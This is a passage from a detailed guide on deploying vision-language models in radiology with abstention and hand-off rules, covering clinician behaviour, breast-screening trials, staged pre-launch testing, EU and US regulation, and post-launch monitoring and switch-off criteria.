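The hand-off rule also changes which cases clinicians see. According to the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, AI could clear about 42% of chest X-rays without a radiologist on average, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million X-rays. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the model clears 548 patients' X-rays, including two from patients with the disease. Radiologists would then read the other 452, and 98 of those patients, or about 22%, would have the disease,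 compared with 10% of all patients.

Radiologists seem more likely to detect disease when it is common. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra mammograms into a practice's normal screening work, where only about 1% of women had cancer. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a test set where cancer was common.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial image classifier. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer, but the radiologists didn't know the proportion.

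| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became readier to recall. But part of the difference must have other causes, since the study radiologists had no earlier images to compare and their recalls had no consequences for patients. A list in which half the cases are cancers also has a far higher share of cancers than most hand-off queues.

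The classifier's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its output moved the radiologists back towards ordinary screening behaviour. They recalled 23 fewer cancers when they saw the output than when they did not. Showing such output in a hand-off queue could therefore reduce the extra vigilance that the queue creates.

A higher rate of disease among the cases handed to clinicians should make them look harder, but an abstention shown alongside other findings may make them undertreat. Nobody has measured the two effects together. Disease is rarer among the films the model accepts than in ordinary work, so radiologists who check a random sample of them may look less carefully and miss some of the same cases as the model, which would make it look safer than it is.

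A hand-off queue does not always contain more disease. If the system also accepts confident "abnormal" answers, the obvious cases leave the queue too, and the remaining films are mainly difficult ones. In Bondi's experiment with wildlife photographs, participants were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs, whereas individual volunteers had been right on 96% of ordinary ones. The groups were different, and the researchers deliberately included many photographs that the classifier got wrong, so the gap overstates the effect of difficulty. Even so, a hospital whose radiologists err on 4% of all films should expect a higher error rate on the films it hands off, and should use that rate when deciding whether a review is worthwhile.

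### Writing the hand-off message

The message should begin with the question the model didn't answer and make clear that the model hasn't ruled the finding out. The reporting software can also require the radiologist to answer that question before signing the report. A radiologist who mistook the model's abstention for a negative result would then at least have to enter "no" deliberately.

The message to the clinician should state what triggered the abstention. If an image check failed, the message can say that the film cuts off the tops of the lungs, which the radiologist can verify at a glance. If the score was too low, the message should say only that, because a VLM's own explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that explanations don't necessarily help clinicians tell right advice from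 wrong.

Urgency is harder to set for an abstention than for a positive finding. Existing triage software moves a scan up the queue when it detects something dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes one hospital deployment in which this cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. An abstention comes with no such finding, so the system should set the urgency from the patient's condition and the worst diagnosis still open. A possible pneumothorax in a breathless man needs an answer within minutes, even if the model rated "no" as more likely.

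The most disputed choice is whether to show the model's tentative answer. Bondi's results favour hiding it, as does an experiment with 863 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Participants who saw AI advice suspended judgement less often, and their accuracy was 17 points lower when the stakes were low and 11 points lower when they were high. In a hospital, a tentative "no" might similarly stop an unsure doctor from ordering the CT scan that would settle the question.

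The best evidence for showing clinicians the model's answer comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI advice came from a model that compared each patient with similar past patients, and it was often poor.

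| What physicians saw | Chose a best treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Showing physicians a single recommendation did no detectable harm, even though following it every time would have been much worse than ignoring it. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about blood pressure drugs. A single recommendation wasn't significantly better than no advice, but it was significantly better than showing the options to avoid.

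This doesn't transfer well to a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient has pneumothorax, because there is no middle ground between the answers as there can be between treatments. Even in the sepsis study, physicians chose the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase was similar for good and poor recommendations. They were also drawn to treatments presented in a list of options. This is a reason not to put a prediction set such as "effusion or pneumonia" in a hand-off message, since clinicians may choose from the list when the right answer isn't on it.

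For yes-or-no findings, the safer default is to hide the model's tentative answer until the clinician has recorded a decision. The software can then show it as a second opinion, although the clinician may still change a right answer to a wrong one.

Here is a poor message for the breathless man:

> Small right pleural effusion. No pneumonia. Pneumothorax: model defers to you (probably absent, 62%).

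The open question comes last, after two findings that might seem to explain his breathlessness. The message also gives away the tentative answer and doesn't say who should act or how soon. A better message would be:

> **This film needs to be checked for pneumothorax now because the patient is breathless.** The model has not assessed or ruled out pneumothorax because its score was below the hospital's limit for this question. The system sent the film to the duty radiologist at 02:10 and will call the consultant if there is no answer by 02:20. The model's other findings will appear after you record your answer.

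The second message combines choices with very different amounts of evidence behind them, and none of these studies tested it as a whole.

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Announce the abstention | Tested. It helped the public with single-question photographs, but clinicians missed more treatments when other predictions stayed visible |
| State that the finding is still open | Partly tested. Clinicians confirmed that they understood this before the AI-assisted cases, and missed treatments still rose |
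| Give the trigger as the reason | Untested for abstentions |
| State the urgency | Tested for positive findings, but not for abstentions |
| Hide the tentative answer | Tested with the public, where it helped. The sepsis study found no harm from showing one recommendation |
| Delay the other findings | Untested |

Delaying the other findings has the clearest drawback, because the radiologist must read the film before getting any help from the draft. A hospital could delay them only when the model abstains on a finding that is dangerous to miss, such as pneumothorax, and otherwise show the rest of the draft immediately.

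## Testing the rule and the clinicians together before launch

A threshold that holds on stored films and a hand-off message that clinicians understand can still fail when used together in a busy emergency department. Before launch, the hospital has to test the model, the rule and the clinicians as one system, which it can do in four stages. The usual reading of films continues during the first three, so most faults should appear while it is still in place.

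| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked retrospective test: the finished system runs once on past cases | Errors, coverage and misses on local films | Whether live images reach the model, and how clinicians react | The upper bound on selective risk is within the error budget |
| Silent running: the system processes live cases, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its answers | Broken connections, new scanners, a threshold that no longer fits | How clinicians react | Coverage and errors stay within limits set in advance |
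| Reader study: clinicians read films alone, with every answer, and with doubtful answers withheld | Whether wrong drafts mislead them, and whether withheld ones lead them to miss disease | How they read real patients' films under normal pressure | Clinicians using the rule miss no more disease than clinicians alone, within an agreed margin |
| Prospective trial: chance decides which patients' films go through the new system | Effects on missed disease, false alarms, delays and workload | Very rare harms, and the effect of later software updates | The main outcome meets the limit set in advance |

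### What to fix beforehand

In a locked test, nobody changes the system once results start coming in. If an engineer rewords the prompt after seeing which films the model got wrong, those films have been used to tune the system and the test needs new ones. For a VLM, the lock has to cover the model version, the prompt, the threshold and the method of computing the confidence score. A vendor that updates a hosted model without notice breaks the lock, so the contract should let the hospital keep one version until testing ends.

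Large studies don't always test a single, fixed version of a system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women in the German programme. During the study, known as PRAIM, the vendor issued ten software updates and changed the AI models three times. This was realistic, since a wider rollout would bring updates too, but the results cover a series of systems rather than one that a hospital could buy.

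The choice of reference diagnosis, the standard for judging whether an answer is correct, can change a result more than the choice of model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google image classifier on 115,973 past British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening visit, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity on the 39-month measure was 43.7%. Of six studies compared in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, two counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted those that appeared during one or two years of follow-up.

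The team also has to name one main outcome, because when a study measures ten, one will often look good by chance. If that outcome is cancer detection, the team also needs to set a limit on false alarms, because a system that recalled everyone would find every visible cancer.

Finally, the plan must state how to count cases that the model doesn't answer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Scottish GEMINI study, estimated that its main way of using AI would cut human reading by up to 31%. That figure leaves out 1,260 women, about one in ten of those whose images reached the software, because their examinations fell outside the software's approved use. If those women still get two human readers, the reduction is about 28%. A hospital should count every eligible patient and use the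 decision each patient received, whoever made it.

### Why misses are hard to count when disease is rare

Screening finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. A test of 10,000 examinations therefore contains about 60 cancers, and each miss lowers sensitivity by 1.7 percentage points. The other 9,940 examinations help measure the false-alarm rate but not sensitivity.

Suppose the AI clears three of the 60 cancers as normal. The estimated miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require 299 cancers without a miss, by the earlier calculation for error budgets, and finding that many cancers takes about 50,000 examinations.

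Checking patient groups separately requires more examinations. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, that is 25,000 to 33,000 examinations per group. They suggest 10,000 to 15,000, which would be enough only if cancer were more than twice as common. Their data included only 21 women of mixed ethnicity with cancer, too few to tell whether the classifier worked well for that group.

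A hospital can add known cancers from its archive to the retrospective test and the reader study but not to a live trial, so the trial has to be large, last a long time or involve several hospitals.

### Cancers that nobody looked for

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines whether anyone checks that result. Suppose a rule accepts 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms as normal, and no radiologist reads them. Three of the 60 women with cancer are in that group. Radiologists read the other 4,000 mammograms and find 50 of the remaining 57 cancers. The hospital's records show 50 cancers, all in examinations that the rule handed off, so the AI appears to have missed none when it actually missed 3 of 60, or 5%.

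If radiologists read only a random tenth of the accepted mammograms, the sample would have a 27% chance of including at least one of the three cancers. The hospital could find the cancers through a cancer registry, but that takes years. Silent running is quicker because radiologists still read every case.

Only follow-up reveals the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) had two years of follow-up on just over a million Norwegian screening examinations. They calculated what would have happened if Vara's software had cleared the 70% with the lowest scores.

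| Cancers | Total | Cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 5,977 | 107 (1.8%) |
| Found between screening rounds | 1,812 | 625 (34.5%) |
| All | 7,789 | 732 (9.4%) |

A study that ended at the screening visit would have put the miss rate at 1.8% instead of 9.4%, because it would not have counted the 625 interval cancers. Radiologists had missed those cancers too, so leaving the cleared mammograms unread would have meant missing only the other 107, and the programme's sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. But a woman who wants to know how far to trust a "normal" result needs the rate based on all 732 cancers, which is about one per 1,000 cleared examinations.

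If checking is incomplete, a cancer that only the AI flagged can look like a false alarm. In GEMINI, radiologists reviewed again all 1,345 examinations that the AI had flagged but that hadn't been recalled after routine reading, and found 11 more cancers. During silent running, a hospital should have someone outside the treating team do the same review. For a suspected pneumothorax, this has to happen within minutes.

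### Two simulations of a divided workload

Breast screening is the best-tested example of dividing work between AI and radiologists. The studies used image classifiers that score mammograms, not VLMs, so they are more useful as examples of how to test such a division than as evidence about VLMs.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a rule with two thresholds. The AI cleared mammograms with very low scores and flagged those with very high scores, and a radiologist decided the rest. The table shows the results at two German screening sites that had supplied no training data.

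| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two together did better than either alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the examinations. The combination worked because the AI was much better on the cases it was confident about. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on separate data, which makes the result more credible. With a looser threshold for "normal" and a stricter one for flagging cancer, the AI cleared 74%, but the gain in sensitivity disappeared.

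The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer, right or wrong. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it couldn't count the ones that both readers had missed.

The rule-out system tested by Pedemonte and colleagues only clears mammograms and never flags any, so it can't add to the cancers that radiologists find and at best loses none. Across three sets of past examinations, it cleared two of the 969 cancers that radiologists had detected. It would have reduced needless callbacks by 12% to 31%. At one American site it cleared none of 95 cancers, but the true loss could still be as high as 3%. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before, which is doubtful because cancer would be more common among them.

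### What silent running caught

After their retrospective test, Kelly and colleagues ran the Google classifier silently on 9,266 women at 12 London screening sites. They had set its threshold using images that were about eight years old. In the first two weeks, the classifier would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

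The classifier still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the threshold was the main problem. A newer scanner was one likely cause. In the retrospective data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on it and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. The researchers reset the threshold, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the human reader's. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, but only to 10% at the second, which missed it because the reader recalled 4.7%.

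Silent running can reveal such a shift within weeks because recalls are common. It takes much longer to reveal misses, since the whole London period included only 73 cancers found at screening.

A prospective test can also expose faults outside the model. In GEMINI, an old piece of software ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women, or 29%, never reached the AI. A retrospective test would not have found this, because it takes images from an archive rather than from the scanner.

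If the team changes the threshold during silent running, it has to start a new period with new cases, because otherwise it would be testing the new threshold on the same films it used to choose it.

### The reader study

The reader study is the first stage in which clinicians see the model's answers, and it needs all three conditions. We can measure the effect of the model by comparing clinicians alone with clinicians who see every answer, but measuring the effect of the rule requires the third condition, in which the rule withholds some answers. The earlier vignette study on respiratory failure had these conditions, but the unaided cases always came first. A better design divides the films into three sets and rotates them across clinicians, so that each clinician reads every film once and each film appears in all three conditions.

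The films should include some that the model gets wrong with high confidence, since the rule will show those drafts to clinicians in practice. The team should also report results separately for films where the rule withholds an answer, because an average over all films could hide a rise in missed disease among those films.

A good result in a reader study doesn't prove a benefit in practice, so the study is more useful for catching a harmful design than for predicting how much a good one will help. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies of digital mammograms, with a pooled AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.81. But it did only about as well as radiologists when compared with their original decisions in real screening. Radiologists in a reader study may lack earlier images or read differently when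 no patient depends on the answer.

### PRAIM and MASAI

In routine screening, PRAIM used the design that Leibig and colleagues had simulated, except that radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI rated as normal. The software marked these as "normal" in the worklist and warned radiologists if they dismissed a mammogram that the AI rated as highly suspicious.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with the AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, while recall rates were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). They diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a warning from the AI and found another 20 in mammograms it had marked as normal.

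These rates depend heavily on a statistical correction. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination and could see the "normal" mark before choosing. Some read the normal cases with the AI and then switched to other software for the difficult ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the adjustment increased the difference from 0.4 to 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis. Their checks support the correction, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

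About 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that might never have caused harm. Later follow-up was needed to determine whether PRAIM's approach reduces interval cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial, mentioned in earlier sections, did randomise women and wait for interval cancers. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, including the main outcome, in January 2026.

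| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. That whole range is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading on this measure. It doesn't establish that AI-supported reading is better, because there were only 175 interval cancers among almost 106,000 women, too few to tell.

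Sensitivity rose significantly with AI. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives later, but others may never have needed treatment.

### One reader fewer, or no reader at all

MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women, and other studies support this. In GEMINI's simulations, the AI served as second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal. This cut reading by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening found. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader altogether, which cut total reading time by 32% even though arbitration readings rose by 60%. Pooled results in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer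 screening* also show no loss of detection when AI sorts the cases, with a detection ratio of 1.02 compared with double reading (range 0.98 to 1.07).

This evidence doesn't show that a mammogram can safely go unread, because a single radiologist can still catch the AI's mistakes, as PRAIM's radiologists did 20 times. There is less evidence for having no reader, and most of it comes from calculation. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the 57% of mammograms marked as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But the radiologists did read those mammograms, and the estimate assumes that they would have read the others in the same way if they hadn't.

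The best prospective evidence is the 2026 trial mentioned earlier, which tested Transpara version 1.7 on 31,301 women in Spain. No human read the low-risk mammograms, and both cancer detection and recalls rose. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that both rates rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version.

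The AI detects no cancers in the mammograms it clears, so the extra detections must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with its help. Those detections could hide missed cancers among the cleared women, because the total detection rate combines both groups. A trial in which no radiologist reads the cleared mammograms should therefore report cancers among cleared women separately, including those found later. The Spanish researchers quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* also want automated image-quality checks in place before any programme adopts the method.

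The distinction matters even more for chest X-rays. European breast screening can drop from two radiologists to one, but usually only one radiologist reports a chest X-ray, and MASAI's result can't support removing the only reader.

None of the studies described here prospectively tested a VLM with a hand-off rule. A hospital that wants to use this combination would have to run such a test itself or with others.

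### A test plan for a chest X-ray VLM

This plan is for a hypothetical group of hospitals that takes 1,000 emergency chest X-rays a day, 2% of which show a pneumothorax. It tests assisted reading, in which clinicians see the model's draft only when the score clears the threshold.

| Fixed in advance | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this adult's frontal chest X-ray show a pneumothorax? |
| Locked system | Model version, prompt, confidence score, threshold and hand-off message |
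| Reference diagnosis | A CT scan within 24 hours if there is one, otherwise two chest radiologists who don't see the model's answer, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Films that get this check | All those on which the model or the radiologist says "yes", and a random sample of the rest |
| Main outcome | Share of pneumothoraces missing from the radiologist's signed report |
| Limits on harm | False alarms and time to a signed report |
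| Unanswered cases | Every eligible film counts, with the decision the patient received |

1. **Locked retrospective test.** Run the system once on recent films, one per patient, that nobody used to choose the prompt or threshold. Use consecutive films to bound selective risk, and add known cases to reach 300 pneumothoraces. Move on if selective risk is within budget and the rule accepts a wrong "no" on at most three of the 300. That result would put the true rate below 3%.
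2. **Silent running.** Run the system on live films for four weeks, which should include about 560 pneumothoraces. A radiologist outside the treating team immediately reviews any film on which the model says "yes" and the treating team has not identified a pneumothorax. Move on if at least 99% of films produce an answer or a recorded reason for not answering, coverage is within five points of the first stage, and selective risk and misses stay within their limits. If anything in the locked system changes, start the four weeks again.
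3. **Reader study.** Ask 20 radiologists to read 240 films, a third of them with a pneumothorax. Each radiologist reads 80 films alone, 80 with every draft and 80 with doubtful drafts withheld. Move on if, on the films where the rule withholds a draft, the radiologists miss no more pneumothoraces than they do alone, within a margin of five points.
4. **Prospective trial.** Let software assign each patient at random before anyone sees the model's answer. Run the model silently on the comparison group too, so that both groups' films get the same checks. Launch if the main outcome is no more than five points worse, allowing for chance, and both limits on harm hold.

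If radiologists alone miss 10% of pneumothoraces and the rule makes no difference, the trial needs about 565 pneumothoraces in each group for an 80% chance of passing. Finding that many would take roughly 57,000 films, or eight weeks' work. A single hospital with 200 films a day would need about nine months.

The sample of films for which the model's and the radiologist's answers are both "no" will contain few pneumothoraces, so the team should also check whether any patient returns with one within a week. Passing this test would justify assisted reading for this one question. Accepting the model's "no" without a radiologist would need a separate trial, with follow-up of every patient whose film nobody read.

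## Oversight, monitoring and the conditions for switching the model off

A model that passes every launch test can still fail a year later, after the hospital replaces a scanner or the vendor updates the software. Before launch, the hospital should name the people who will watch for such failures and have the authority to act on them, because during an incident everyone can easily assume that someone else is dealing with it.

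### Who owns the rule

| Question | A workable answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns the threshold? | One senior clinician, named in the hospital's policy |
| Who may change it? | The owner, once local cases support the new threshold. The vendor may not |
| Who answers for an accepted error? | The hospital, if no clinician reviewed the answer. In assisted reading, the radiologist who signed the report shares the responsibility |
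| Who may return all cases to clinicians? | Any radiologist on duty, at any hour, without asking permission |

Stopping the system should be easier than loosening the abstention threshold, because a needless stop adds some hours of reading for clinicians, while a threshold that is too loose lets errors through until somebody finds them.

The most likely dispute is over who is responsible for errors in answers accepted without review. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, places ultimate responsibility on the people who design and operate the AI. It adds that liability for poor care may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician. If a hospital made a radiologist sign a daily list of these accepted answers, it would be making someone with no control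 over the result take the blame. The hospital chose the error budget, so it should answer to the patient and settle with the vendor afterwards if the software was at fault.

The right to switch the system off is of little use unless the hospital has people to read the films. If the system normally accepts 600 of 1,000 films a day, switching it off raises the clinicians' work from 400 films a day to 1,000. The hospital needs a standing arrangement for reading the extra films, such as a contract with an outside reading service. It also needs radiologists who have kept their skills by regularly reading some films unaided.

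### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it in use can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to review every output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, and must suspend the system if the hospital has reason to think using it presents a risk.

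These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, though, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. However, organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

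The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, already applies to these products and requires makers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. A missed pneumothorax that led to serious harm could qualify, even though the software harmed the patient only indirectly. The two laws overlap, and the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

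### What US law requires

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, so a VLM that reads X-rays for diagnosis is a device. For software that might qualify for the exemption, the FDA's January 2026 guidance considers whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

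A maker that expects to update its product can submit a predetermined change control plan. Final FDA guidance from August 2025 lets the maker carry out the changes in that plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). An FDA agenda has listed broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life as still to be finalised. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

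The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI comes closest to addressing abstention. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, lists ten proposed tests. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and counts false confidence as a safety failure. Another penalises needless refusals, so a device couldn't pass by abstaining on everything. The agency's outside advisers had asked in 2024 for makers to supply uncertainty estimates, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

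None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* requests early input, and it drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take several months or years.

| Text | What it contains on uncertainty or abstention |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to disregard an output. There is no rule on when the system itself should abstain |
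| MDR | The maker must state the limits of accuracy of a diagnostic device. There is no rule for doubtful individual cases |
| FDA decision-support guidance | It concerns the clinician's ability to check a recommendation, and sets no confidence limit |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | It governs updates, and sets no standard for abstaining |
| FDA discussion paper | It proposes tests of calibration and deferral, but binds nobody |

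A hospital therefore has to set its own error budget and threshold and be able to defend them, because it can't take either from any of these texts.

### What to monitor

| Measure | What a change can mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off rate | A new scanner, different patients or an unannounced update | Whether the accepted answers are right |
| Clinicians' disagreement with drafts | A rise suggests a worse model. A fall suggests a better model or less careful reading | Mistakes that the clinicians share |
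| Time from hand-off to decision | Too few readers, or messages that reach the wrong person | Errors in the decision itself |
| Results by patient group | A fault that affects some patients more than others | Problems in groups with few cases |
| Random review of accepted cases | A change in the true error rate | Small changes, for weeks or months |

The hand-off rate gives the earliest warning because staff can measure it without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. If the system normally hands off 400 of 1,000 films a day, chance alone will rarely move that number by more than about 30, so a day with 450 hand-offs is worth investigating. But a model can start making more mistakes while its confidence scores stay the same, in which case the hand-off rate will not change.

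Brady and colleagues suggest regularly rerunning the software on a fixed set of cases that includes difficult and borderline ones. When random sampling is switched off in a VLM, a changed answer or score suggests that someone has altered the system. This test can run every night, but it can't detect a change in the patients because the test cases stay the same.

Brady and colleagues also recommend considering how likely staff are to notice and correct each kind of error, and what happens to the patient if they don't. When the model's output is accepted without review, staff have almost no chance of noticing an error at the time, so random review has to catch it later. Hospitals may neglect this review. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess the accuracy of their AI.

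### How long a weekly audit takes to raise an alarm

Suppose a hospital accepts 4,200 of the model's answers a week without review and has an error budget of 1%. Each week, radiologists read a random sample of 100 films from those cases without seeing the model's answers. A fault then raises the true error rate from 0.5% to 2%, so the number of wrong answers accepted each week rises from 21 to 84.

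The audit finds an average of one error every two weeks before the fault and two a week after it. Individual weeks vary a lot. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k errors is:

P(k) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 100. Even at a 2% error rate, a week has a 13% chance of no errors and a 27% chance of only one. The hospital can't respond to every error either, because 39% of normal weeks contain at least one.

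| Alarm rule | False alarms at 0.5% | Average wait at 2% | Weeks until an alarm is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more errors in a week | Every 11 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 4 |
| 3 or more errors in a week | Every 71 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 8 |
| 4 or more errors in a week | Every 11.5 years | 7.1 weeks | 20 |
| Running total reaches 3 | Every 3.4 years | 3.5 weeks | 8 |

The hospital keeps a running total by adding each week's errors and subtracting one, without letting the total fall below zero. If the total starts at zero and the next three weeks have one, three and two errors, it will be 0, then 2, then 3, which triggers the alarm. This rule takes about as long to detect a real rise in errors as a weekly limit of three, but it gives far fewer false alarms because it also uses evidence from earlier weeks.

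With a weekly limit of three errors, an unlucky hospital could wait eight weeks for an alarm and accept about 500 more wrong answers than it would have at the old error rate. The simplest remedy is a bigger audit. With 500 reviews a week and a limit of eight errors, an alarm within two weeks is about 95% likely, and false alarms occur less than once every four years.

Another remedy is a lower limit, which adds less work than it seems to. When the alarm goes off, the hospital returns all cases to clinicians and leaves the model running silently. In one day, clinicians read about 600 films whose answers the system would have accepted. These should contain about three errors if the rate is still 0.5%, and about 12 if it has risen to 2%. A false alarm therefore requires roughly 600 extra readings. With a limit of two errors a week, false alarms add an average of about 54 readings a week. The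 hospital also catches the fault 1.4 weeks sooner than with a limit of three, preventing about 90 wrong answers.

The calculation assumes the reviewers are right. If they err on 4% of films, they will wrongly dispute about four answers a week, many more than the model's real errors. A second reader therefore has to settle each disagreement before it counts as a model error. Small patient groups also need extra sampling. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients supplies ten of the 100 weekly films, so even at an error rate of 2% the audit would find only about one error in that group every five weeks.

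### Why every update creates a new system

Evidence for a threshold applies only to the combination of model, prompt and confidence score that was tested. Brady and colleagues describe a commercial breast screening product whose recall rate changed substantially after an update, so its threshold needed to be recalibrated.

An update can cause trouble even when it improves the model. Suppose the old version scores 40% of films at 0.95 or higher, and a more accurate new version scores 85% of them that high. If the hospital keeps its threshold of 0.95, it accepts more than twice as many answers, and nobody has checked the error rate among the additional ones. A reworded prompt can have the same effect.

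The hospital should keep the old version in use while the new one goes through the locked test, certification and silent running. If the vendor withdraws the old version before then, the cases go back to clinicians. The hospital needs a new reader study if the drafts or hand-off messages change noticeably. For a change that shouldn't affect the answers, such as a move to another server, the hospital can rerun its fixed test cases and keep the threshold if every answer and score matches.

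Many VLM products run on a model from another company, which may change it without telling the product's maker. The FDA paper asks how makers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. Hospitals need the same terms, both during testing and after launch.

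A regulator may let the maker release an update, for example under an FDA-authorised change plan, but the hospital still has to test on its own patients whether its threshold still works. In Europe, a hospital that rewrites the prompt of a certified product may take on some of the maker's legal duties, so it should get the maker's agreement first.

### When to switch the model off

| Trigger | What stops | What must happen before a restart |
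|---|---|---|
| An answer enters the wrong patient's record | The whole system | Engineers find the cause and show that images and answers match again |
| The model changes without notice | The whole system | The new version passes the tests for a new system |
| The random review reaches its limit | All unreviewed acceptance | A larger check puts the error rate within budget, or the hospital certifies a new threshold |
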